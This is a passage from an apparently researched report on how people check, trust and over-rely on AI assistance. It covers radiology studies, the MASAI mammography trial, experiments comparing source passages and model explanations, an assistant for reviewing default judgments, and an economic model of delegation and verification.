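The average combines large effects in both directions. The AI improved readings when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worsened them when it gave an intermediate one. It also improved the readings of radiologists who were unsure on their own, and worsened the readings of those who were already confident that a finding was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a doctor combines two opinions. It works with odds, so a 20% probability becomes odds of 1 to 4:

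log odds after seeing the AI = own weight × own log odds + AI weight × log of the AI's evidence

The AI's evidence is the factor by which its score should multiply the odds. A doctor who reasons perfectly gives a weight of 1 to both their own judgement and the AI's evidence, and counts only what the AI adds to what the doctor has already seen. The radiologists gave their own judgement an estimated weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26.

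Giving the AI too little weight wastes information, but it can't cause the harm. A doctor who gives their own judgement full weight and adjusts their estimate too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the best estimate than before. The evidence supports any resulting change in diagnosis.

The second, more damaging mistake was that radiologists treated the AI's score as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose that 15% of all patients have a finding, and 30% of patients with a certain AI score do. On its own, that score multiplies the odds of a finding by about 2.4. Under the estimated weights, a radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow and put the probability at 20% would raise it to about 27%.

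But the AI may be reacting to the same shadow, in which case its score adds no information and the probability should stay at 20%. If the AI usually gives similar shadows a much higher score, the radiologist should lower the estimate.

The next table groups the cases by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's score as independent evidence. Error is again the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict.

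| Effect of treating the AI's score as independent | Share of cases | Observed change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Moves the estimate the right way, but may overshoot | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Moves the estimate the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The AI made estimates worse on average in three-quarters of cases. The improvement in the other quarter almost exactly cancelled this, leaving a weighted total increase of about 0.2 points.

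Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood the AI's probabilities. Before starting, participants saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, along with its accuracy on various findings. They could have learned from this roughly how accurate the AI was, but probably not how much of its evidence they had already used.

### Giving a case to the doctor or to the machine

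If doctors combine the AI's opinion with their own badly, it may be better to use only one of the two. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the AI alone, a doctor without it, or a doctor with it should diagnose airspace opacity at each level of the AI's score. They priced a human reading at $10 and tried a wide range of costs for a missed diagnosis.

If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs a great deal more, doctors should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI alone did better than doctors using it when it was confident that the finding was absent, but doctors did better than the AI when it was uncertain. The most accurate division of labour would reduce errors and save about $4.90 per patient compared with having a doctor read every case unaided.

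Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, given how radiologists behave now, they and the AI should mostly read separate cases. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would show them the AI's opinion on every case they read and, at a cost of $10,000 for a missed diagnosis, have them read 79% of cases.

The savings are also less certain than the accuracy results. The calculation covers one finding at a time, but a radiologist looks at the whole image. If the AI checks for airspace opacity and a doctor still has to look for broken ribs, the hospital saves little reading time. Doctors may also read differently once they know they receive only the cases that are difficult for the AI.

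Doctors may get better at using the machine over time, which an experiment lasting a few sessions can't show. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software reported at first, and 12% by the second year.

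The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have been checking it less. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the period, which would encourage less checking. Patient mortality did not change. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not reported, neither the radiologist nor the software found a clot in 54% of later scans within 30 days. Some of those diagnoses were probably wrong, though in other patients treatment may have dissolved the clot.

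### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Researchers can test over-reliance more directly by including suggestions they know to be wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with radiologists at different levels of experience. The AI suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong.

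RSNA, the radiologists' society that publishes *Radiology*, reports that the least experienced readers were right almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 45.5% when it was wrong. These figures imply that, across the 40 cases, the least experienced readers were right about 62% of the time and the most experienced about 71%, compared with 70% for a reader who copied every suggestion.

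Experience reduced over-reliance on the AI but didn't remove it. According to Diagnostic Imaging, nobody read the mammograms without the AI, so it is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy came from its suggestions. Some of the 12 cases may have been harder to read.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compares readers' performance with and without newer commercial software. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and read them again with the AI six weeks later. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set, leaving them unmarked. The median reader found 71% of those 14 cancers unaided and 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that readers also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases when they used the AI.

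By contrast, readers did better when the AI raised a false alarm, and the share they correctly cleared of 14 healthy cases it had marked rose from 21% to 39%. The software showed a suspicion score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers. But all readers used the AI in the second round, so they may simply have become more reluctant to call women back. That would raise the number of healthy cases cleared and lower the number of cancers found, whatever the AI suggested.

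The study recommends that developers set the software to miss fewer cancers, even if it raises more false alarms, since readers seem able to dismiss those. It also warns against adding marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives median reading times of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

A test set in which the AI misses 35% of cancers exaggerates the overall harm. If readers' detection rate falls by 32 percentage points on the cancers the AI misses, it must rise by about 17 points on the cancers the AI marks to make up for the loss. If the AI missed only 10% of cancers, a rise of less than four points on the marked cancers would be enough.

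Results can be better with less artificial sets of images. Hall (2025) reports in *Mammography Study* that 12 radiologists who read 150 screening mammograms had a 4% higher AUROC with AI and took no longer. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), the paper on that experiment, reports that with AI they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This makes the search more efficient when the software has marked the cancer, but could make radiologists more likely to miss a cancer it has not marked.

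### A risk score that decides how many doctors read a mammogram

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested the second way of dividing the work in Sweden's national screening programme, where two radiologists usually read each mammogram. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

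In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read examinations with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

The latest results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*. The main outcome was interval cancer, which is breast cancer that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates. The table adds detection figures from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* and recall figures from *Augmentation or erosion?*, which cover only the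 first 80,033 women.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women recalled for further tests (interim) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (interim) | 1.5% | 1.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, about 75 additional cases, with no significant increase in false positives in the full trial. It also reduced the screen-reading workload by 44.2%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations had a single reader. That is 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a 45% reduction, so the workload figure appears to be based on the number of readings. If the AI's marks slow each reading, the saving in hours would be smaller.

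The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The trial showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, but Gommers acknowledges in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was not large enough to show that it was better.

Sensitivity, the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, improved significantly. It was 73.8% with standard reading, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* puts the increase at 6.7 points. This is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems, because sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including those that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). If the interval rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen by about 4.5 points. The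 position paper argues against overdiagnosis as the explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

### Which checks the trial removed

Most second readings are unlikely to find a cancer. Suppose 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the software gives a high score to 1,000 women, including 72 of the 80. A second radiologist would then read about 14 high-scoring mammograms for each cancer present, compared with 1,125 of the others. MASAI suggests that a screening programme can drop the second reading for low-scoring mammograms, where so few cancers remain, without losing overall accuracy. It did not test dropping the first reading, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

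The trial also can't show how much of the extra detection came from using the risk score to allocate readers and how much came from the marks, since the AI group had both. It can't establish complementary performance either, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, which met that trial's standard for being no worse.

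The rule also differs from the confidence routing used in fact-checking, which sent people the answers with the lowest confidence scores. MASAI's software assigns extra readers to the mammograms it rates as suspicious. If it misses a cancer and gives the mammogram a low score, only one radiologist reads it, with no mark on the tumour. Taib's readers did worst under those conditions. The interval results suggest that such misses did not outweigh the benefits in MASAI, but they don't show how often the misses occurred.

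A radiologist who knew the software's weaknesses might catch some of these cancers. For example, if the software often missed a particular type of tumour, the radiologist could look for that type and ask for a second reading when in doubt. MASAI randomly assigned women to different ways of having their mammograms read, but did not vary what radiologists knew about the software's errors. To measure the value of that knowledge, a trial would have to tell only some radiologists about the weaknesses, then compare how many interval cancers followed the low-scoring mammograms each group read.

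## What happens when a check becomes cheaper or dearer

The MASAI trial saved radiologists' time by dropping most second readings. Designers can also save time by making each check easier, for example by showing the passage an answer came from. If people check whenever the likely benefit is worth the effort, easier checks should also lead them to check more often and accept fewer wrong answers.

### Changing the price directly

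In *Age-Related Differences in Reliance Behavior Attributable to Costs*, Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008) varied the cost of errors and the cost of checking in a counting task. Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 and sixteen aged 65 to 74 worked with an imperfect decision aid. The researchers recorded how often people agreed with the aid without counting for themselves.

People relied on the aid less when errors cost more. They also tended to rely on it too little, which on this measure suggests that they counted for themselves too often. Younger people adjusted more to changes in cost than older people did. However, Rogers's *Progress Report Summary*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports no significant difference in how much the two groups relied on the aid. Ezer and colleagues suggest that older adults may have found it harder to keep track of the changing costs, and advise designers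 to consider stating the costs explicitly.

According to the paper's abstract, people relied on the aid more when verification was cheaper. This is puzzling, because one would expect them to do the count themselves more often in that case. The abstract doesn't explain the result, and the wording may be a slip. The experiment had only 32 participants, and its measure combines reliance on right and wrong advice, so it provides little evidence about over-reliance.

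Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea more directly. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They could rely on its answer, which took no effort, or they could solve the maze themselves or check the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that people would be more likely to solve or check when doing so became easier or more rewarding.

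| What the researchers varied or measured | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the maze | 340 | Explanations reduced over-reliance on harder mazes but not on easy ones |
| Effort needed to use the explanation (two studies) | 340 and 286 | Over-reliance fell more when explanations took less effort |
| Payment for a right answer | 114 | Over-reliance fell as the payment rose |
| Money value people put on explanations | 76 | People valued explanations more when these were easier to understand or the task was harder |

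The samples add up to more than 731, so some people's results apparently count towards more than one study.

Explanations save more effort when a task is harder, which helps explain why people don't simply give up and trust the machine, as might be expected. Finding a way through a large maze takes much longer than checking a proposed route, so an explanation that shows the route saves a lot of effort. In a small maze, people can find the exit about as quickly as they can read an explanation, so it saves them almost nothing.

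Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. In one, people answered questions about a text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the text. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and checking the AI's list of ingredients took about as much effort as making the estimate.

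Designers can also try to make relying on the machine less convenient. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with "cognitive forcing", such as making people wait before they see an explanation. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but it also made people use fewer of the AI's right answers.

Payment improved accuracy in the mazes, but on harder tasks, bonuses made no clear difference to how well Agarwal's radiologists used the AI and did not stop Recchia's freelancers from becoming surer of wrong answers. Anyone who spends enough time on a maze can find the exit, so paying for effort improves accuracy, but effort can't make up for a lack of legal training in the same way.

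### Source passages against a model's explanation

A tool can make an answer easier to check by finding the relevant evidence or by telling the person what the evidence shows. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these kinds of help in a study of 162 people recruited online. Participants read a table of answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. For each article, the table gave the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants judged whether each of the 15 answers was correct.

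One group could open the whole article as a PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The second and third groups could not open the article.

The model's original answers were all correct, so the researchers asked it for plausible wrong ones, which made up about 30% of the answers participants saw. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

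The table shows the results. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong.

| What people could read | Time per answer | Judgements that were right | Answers accepted | Wrong answers detected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
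| A model's explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

Both tools saved time, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who read explanations detected significantly fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups, but their overall accuracy was similar because they also rejected very few right answers. Yet they were as confident in their judgements as everyone else.

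Explanations made checking faster but did not reduce the time taken to find each error. At these speeds, people checking 100 answers with the whole article would spend about 76 minutes and detect 22 errors, or one every three and a half minutes. People with explanations would finish in 42 minutes but detect only 12 errors, which is about the same rate. People with the retrieved paragraphs would detect 24 errors in 55 minutes, or one every 2.3 minutes. These figures are rough because Irons and colleagues measured time only for correct judgements.

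The similarity in overall accuracy also depends on how many answers were wrong. Suppose the assistant were right 95% of the time, and people caught wrong answers and rejected right ones at the same rates as before. People with the whole article would judge 90% of answers correctly and people with the paragraphs 84%. Those with explanations would reach 95%, about what they would get by accepting every answer unchecked. A designer who compared only overall accuracy could choose the tool with which people miss the most errors. In practice, people would probably reject fewer answers once they noticed that most were right.

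The three kinds of help made no difference to accuracy on short answers, such as a location. But on answers that combined several facts or summarised a finding, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. People with the paragraphs were somewhat less accurate than those with the whole article, though not significantly, and they accepted fewer of these answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm them. This part of the analysis was exploratory.

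The experiment may make explanations look worse than they need to be. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had asked the model to justify the answer it was given. The model still sometimes explained why an answer was wrong, but one asked to test each answer would probably mislead people less often.

Irons and colleagues also excluded results where people appeared not to have opened the material they were given, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. The experiment therefore measures how well people check with each kind of help, but it can't show whether more people choose to check when the help takes less effort to use. The maze studies come closer to testing that.

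### Links that people have to open

Chatbots often give an explanation and links to sources in the same response. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of the two in an experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers prepared its responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search tool built on language models. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and with and without links they could open.

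Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Links made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though this increase was smaller than with explanations.

Links make checking easier, but less so than quoted passages, because people still have to open the page and find the relevant part. In an earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, people rarely clicked on the links. Links can also give false confidence to people who treat them as a sign of quality without reading the linked pages. Participants were more confident in their answers and less likely to ask follow-up questions when the response contained an explanation, links or both, so explanations and links may discourage other ways of checking.

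When an answer was wrong, people relied on it less if its explanation contradicted itself than if the explanation was consistent or missing. A contradiction can be a warning that takes little effort to notice, since the reader doesn't need to open a source or know the subject. However, Kim and colleagues used inconsistencies that arose naturally in the models' responses, so the questions that produced them may also have differed in other ways, such as how implausible the wrong answer was.

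### Reviewing default judgments with cited evidence

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested cited evidence on a task closer to real work. A court can give a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff have to find any defects in the claim themselves, and they spend about four minutes on each case. The researchers audited 188 default judgments and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

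The researchers built an assistant that checks whether a case meets seven legal requirements. For each part of a requirement, it retrieves the relevant pages and uses GPT-4.1 to extract quotations and tables. The software looks for each extract in the original documents and discards any that it can't find. The model then uses the remaining extracts to write a recommendation with an explanation and citations. Users can open the cited page with the passage highlighted.

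In the experiment, 66 law students took an 80-minute training course and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to 10 minutes per case. Case files averaged about 55 pages. Half of the 408 reviews came from students with the assistant and the other half from students without it.

The table shows accuracy for each requirement. Defects are the cases that failed the requirement, out of 204 reviewed in each condition.

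| Requirement | Defects | Student alone | Assistant alone | Student with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date is proven and the claim is in time | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt is proven | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address is proven | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Later owners of the debt are named and proven | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
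| Debtor's agreement to the debt is documented | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| File includes a valid sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster than students without it. Both differences were statistically significant, but the accuracy gains for individual requirements were significant only for the last payment date, the balance and the address.

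Students with the assistant were also more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. But the average advantage was only about one point, and Worledge and colleagues do not show that it is statistically significant, so the result is weak evidence of complementary performance.

As with the chest X-rays, accuracy is a poor guide here because defects are rare. Each condition had 89 defects among its 1,428 decisions, so someone who approved every requirement without reading it would have been right about 94% of the time, as often as students with the assistant.

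The assistant mainly prevented false alarms and only slightly increased the number of defects found. Students working alone detected about 67 of the 89 defects and wrongly rejected about 143 requirements that had been met. Students with the assistant detected about 75 defects and wrongly rejected about 76 requirements. These counts are calculated from the reported rates.

Court staff might benefit differently. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none for failing these requirements, but Worledge and colleagues found major defects in six. Reviewers who approve almost everything raise few false alarms, so the assistant would have to improve their accuracy by helping them find more defects.

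Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but do not give an overall percentage. The assistant was wrong on about 104 of the 1,428 decisions, so if "most" means more than half, the students corrected at least 53 errors. But students with the assistant made only about 14 fewer mistakes than the assistant alone. On that reading, they must also have turned about 39 or more right recommendations into wrong decisions, which cancelled most of the benefit of catching errors.

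They also missed some mistakes that the assistant made and students working alone did not. Worledge and colleagues count this as over-reliance and say it affected few cases per requirement.

The time savings fit the idea that tools help most when an answer is easier to verify than to find. Students saved about 30% or more of their time on four requirements that involve searching several pages for a fact. They saved much less when they only had to look in one place, as with proof that the debtor agreed to the debt, or when they had to reason about the evidence, as with the debt's later owners. Neither of these smaller savings was statistically significant.

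These results come from students who had just learned the task and used a checklist that court staff do not normally have. The students also had more than twice as long per case as court staff usually take. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which could show whether staff keep opening the cited pages once they are used to the assistant.

### Decisions that stay hard with the evidence in view

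A check that takes little effort is useful only if the person can judge what it shows. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied decisions where all the evidence was on the screen. Two hundred people read short biographies and decided whether each subject was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced that answer.

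The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If *m* is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (*m* − 0.2) / 0.8

With five professions to choose from, *m* can't fall below 0.2, so the difficulty score runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the choices are evenly spread. To test over-reliance, the researchers used 14 biographies that the AI had classified wrongly. The biographies' scores ranged from 0.1, where about 92% of people chose the same profession, to 0.66, where about 47% did.

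The highlighted words reduced over-reliance when decisions were easy, but the effect disappeared as decisions became harder. They may have increased over-reliance on the hardest decisions. Zhang and colleagues had expected no effect on easy decisions, because people could make those without help.

For example, an AI might label a surgeon a professor and highlight the word "university" in the person's biography. If the rest of the biography is about operations, the reader can see that one word is a poor reason for the answer. If the surgeon also teaches, the same highlight may look like good evidence. The reader understands the explanation in both cases, but can tell that the AI is wrong only in the first.

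This is consistent with the maze studies, where explanations helped more as the task became harder, because the two tasks are hard for different reasons. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can recognise a route that works. With an ambiguous biography, people can read the whole short text and still be unsure. Zhang and colleagues make this distinction and compare their task to medical images, where some cases are harder to diagnose although the image is no more complex.

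The two experiments also used different kinds of explanation. One showed a route, which people could test, while the other highlighted words, which showed only what had influenced the AI. Zhang's participants earned one penny for each right answer and never learned whether they had been right, so they had little reason to think hard about difficult cases. Better pay might have made them more careful, but they would still have had only the evidence in the biographies.

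### Help with searching and help with judging

Irons and colleagues explain their results with a distinction from earlier research on automation. Machines that gather information usually improve people's performance, while machines that recommend a decision can make people less likely to notice errors. Retrieved paragraphs shorten the search but leave the judgement to the reader. An explanation that argues for an answer also supplies part of the judgement, and a reader in a hurry can accept it without checking.

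Studies generally support this distinction. Links and explanations had similarly contrasting effects in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Jain's fact-checkers missed more of the machine's errors when they saw its reasoning and verdicts than when they saw only evidence.

But explanations can also help. They reduced over-reliance in the harder mazes because people could test them more easily than they could solve the maze. Even the misleading explanations in Kim's experiment revealed some errors by contradicting themselves. An explanation seems to help when it gives the reader something specific to test, and to do harm when agreeing with it is much easier than testing it.

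Help with searching can also go wrong. Irons and colleagues retrieved paragraphs by matching words in the answer, which can miss a paragraph that contradicts the answer in different words. A person who sees only the selected passages can't easily tell what is missing. Irons and colleagues suggest offering several kinds of support together, so that people can turn to the full source when a passage isn't enough, but did not test this.

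The assistant for default judgments combined both kinds of help, because each recommendation came with an explanation and cited passages. Worledge and colleagues didn't test recommendations without citations, or citations without recommendations, so their results can't show which of the two made students faster and more accurate. If the passages accounted for most of the improvement, the court could hide the recommendation until a reviewer had made a decision, and reviewers might then miss fewer of the errors that students working alone would have caught.

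## Why a better machine can lead people to check less

Quoted passages and highlighted pages make answers easier to check, but how useful a check is also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. A person who checks ten answers will come across about two errors if one answer in five is wrong, but probably none if one in a hundred is wrong.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs the value of checking an answer against the effort it takes. The worker knows how accurate the assistant is and reasons correctly, so any drop in checking comes from incentives, not from carelessness or misplaced trust.

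### What the worker weighs up

The worker either does a task alone or delegates it to the assistant. After delegating, the worker chooses how much effort *s*, from 0 to 1, to spend checking the answer. More effort raises the detection rate, φ(*s*), but each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. If the worker detects an error, they redo the task from scratch.

Let *a* be the assistant's accuracy and *r* the worker's own. Then

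accuracy after delegating = *a* + (1 − *a*)·φ(*s*)·*r*

This is the earlier formula for accuracy after a check, without the false overrides.

The worker gains a benefit *b* from a right answer, suffers a loss ℓ from a wrong one, and pays a cost *C* in time and effort for doing a task. Turning a wrong answer into a right one is therefore worth *b* + ℓ, and

return to checking = (1 − *a*)·((*b* + ℓ)·*r* − *C*)·φ(*s*) − cost of effort

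The first part is the chance that the answer is wrong. The bracket is what the worker expects to gain by redoing a wrong answer, minus the effort of redoing it. Multiplying by the detection rate accounts for errors the check misses. A more accurate assistant makes the first part smaller, so the worker stops checking sooner.

### What it is worth to know the weak half

The following example uses payoffs from the paper's own illustration, for a worker in the middle of its two scales of ability. Here *b* + ℓ is 14, *r* is 75%, *C* is 2.5, the detection rate is 1 − 1/(1 + *s*), and effort *s* costs *s*. The return is greatest when

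*s* = √(8(1 − *a*)) − 1

or zero if that is negative. (This comes from maximising the return directly, because the paper's printed formula for the best effort doesn't match its own condition for a maximum.)

Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time on half the tasks and 65% of the time on the other half. A worker who knows only the 80% average has no reason to check some answers more carefully than others, so they check them all lightly. If they knew which half was weaker, they would check only that half.

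| | Knows only the average | Knows the weak half |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per task, strong half | 0.26 | 0 |
| Effort per task, weak half | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy, strong half | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy, weak half | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Accuracy, all tasks | 83.1% | 85.3% |
| Average return to checking per task | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Both workers exceed the assistant's 80% accuracy and their own 75%. The informed worker is 2.1 points more accurate than the other and gets about three times the return. The informed worker also puts in more effort, because checking is more worthwhile when a worker knows where to do it. With the same total effort as the other worker, the informed worker would be 84.5% accurate, so about two-thirds of the difference in accuracy comes from aiming the effort and one-third from the extra effort.

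In the weak half, the informed worker is about as accurate as someone who redoes every task, at roughly 40% of the cost.

With these numbers, a worker who knows only the assistant's average accuracy stops checking once it exceeds 87.5%. Suppose the assistant improves to 90% accuracy, with 99% in the strong half and 81% in the weak half. The uninformed worker then accepts every answer and is right 90% of the time. The informed worker still finds it worthwhile to check the weak half, and reaches 91.3%.

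### Small differences in ability, large differences in behaviour

Workers in the model differ in how many errors they detect for a given effort and in how cheaply they can do the task themselves. Huang and colleagues show that these two abilities sort workers into three regimes:

- manual work, in which the worker does the task alone
- pure delegation, in which the worker accepts the assistant's answer unchecked
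- verified delegation, in which the worker delegates and then checks.

In the paper's main illustration, the assistant is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. By delegating without a check, the worker therefore loses 14 × 0.1 = 1.4 from lower accuracy and saves *C*. A poor checker does the task alone if *C* is just below 1.4 but delegates everything if *C* is just above it, which lowers accuracy from 75% to 65%.

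This happens because the payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating them all is too. The amount of checking can also jump. For a fast worker with a *C* of 1, a slight improvement in checking skill can cause a switch from manual work to delegation with a checking effort of about 0.75. The move from accepting everything to checking is gradual because effort rises from zero.

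Real workers probably change less abruptly. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty that grows faster as people delegate more, some workers delegated only part of their work, and the shift from manual work to delegation became gradual. When they limited workers' time, some people who would have done the task themselves no longer could, and because they were poor checkers, they accepted the assistant's answers unchecked.

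### When the worker gains and the employer loses

A right answer usually matters more to an employer than to the worker, and the employer bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort. In the paper's example, a right answer rather than a wrong one is worth 26 to the employer and 14 to the worker, and the employer gives the worker's effort 30% of the weight the worker gives it.

The table compares two workers who are equally good at the task but differ in how well they check. The first column shows the results either would get without the assistant. The middle column shows the results of a worker who doesn't check, because even at full effort they would detect only about 23% of errors. The last column shows the results of the worker from the earlier example, who would detect half.

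| | Either worker, without the assistant | Poor checker, with it | Better checker, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 65% | 75.6% |
| Worker's costs | 2.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Value to the worker | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Value to the employer | 6.75 | 4.9 | 7.3 |

When the worker who checks poorly delegates, the worker gains 1.1 and the employer loses 1.85. This is over-reliance as this report uses the term, even though the worker knows exactly how often the assistant is wrong.

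A better assistant can make results worse. A worker who checks just as poorly but does the task quickly, at a *C* of 1, ignores an assistant that is right 65% of the time and gets 75% right alone. If the assistant improves to 70%, the worker starts accepting its answers, and accuracy falls to 70%. Any assistant between about 68% and 75% accurate would make this worker less accurate than working alone.

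Overestimating the assistant has a similar effect. If the same worker believed that the 65% assistant was right 70% of the time, they would delegate to it and get 65% right. Huang and colleagues found that such overestimates enlarge the group of workers whose results get worse. Underestimates make more people work alone, which avoids some of the harm but loses some of the gains.

In this model, though, a better assistant still helps someone who already delegates, because the drop in checking cancels only part of the improvement. When the assistant's accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, the worker in the earlier example detects only 9% of its errors instead of 29%, but combined accuracy still rises from 80.5% to 86.0%.

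### One clinician's figures

Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit the model using data from one clinician in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. They counted a case as right only if all 14 findings matched the experts' labels. Of 38 cases, the clinician alone got 17 right (44.7%), the machine alone 14 (36.8%), and the clinician with the machine 15 (39.5%). These counts are so close that a difference of a couple of cases could change their order.

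Huang and colleagues report that the clinician took 172.5 seconds per case alone and an estimated 116.8 seconds with the machine, but the recorded time was longer with the machine than without it. They attributed part of the recorded time to reading and filling in the interface. To remove that part, they subtracted the time of a full unaided reading for the share of cases in which the clinician and the machine gave the same answers. That is a large allowance for entering data, so the apparent saving of 56 seconds is not good evidence that the machine made the work faster.

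From these figures, Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician detected about 9% of the machine's errors. Under the model, this clinician should work without the machine. That agrees with the accuracy figures, but the experiment's design determined when the clinician saw the machine's output, so the data can't show what the clinician would have chosen. The researchers present this as a way of mapping data onto the model and don't claim that it validates the model.

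### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out false overrides, in which a person rejects a right answer, so Huang and colleagues dropped the cases in which the clinician seemed to do this, about 4.9% of the total. If workers in the example with two halves reject 5% of the right answers they check, accuracy falls from 83.1% to 82.1% for the worker who checks everything, and from 85.3% to 84.9% for the one who checks only the weak half. Leaving out false overrides therefore makes checking everything look better than it is.

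Another assumption in the model is that a worker who redoes a task is as likely to get it right as on any other task, even though the assistant has just failed on it. If the workers in the example could repair only half of the errors they caught, checking would also be less worth the effort. The worker who knew only the average would stop checking and stay at 80%, while the informed worker would check a little and reach 81.8%.

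Workers in the model also don't learn. They never discover where the machine is weak by trusting a wrong answer, as the players of the Marvin game did, and they don't lose skill by delegating.

### Recruiters with a good and a less good assistant

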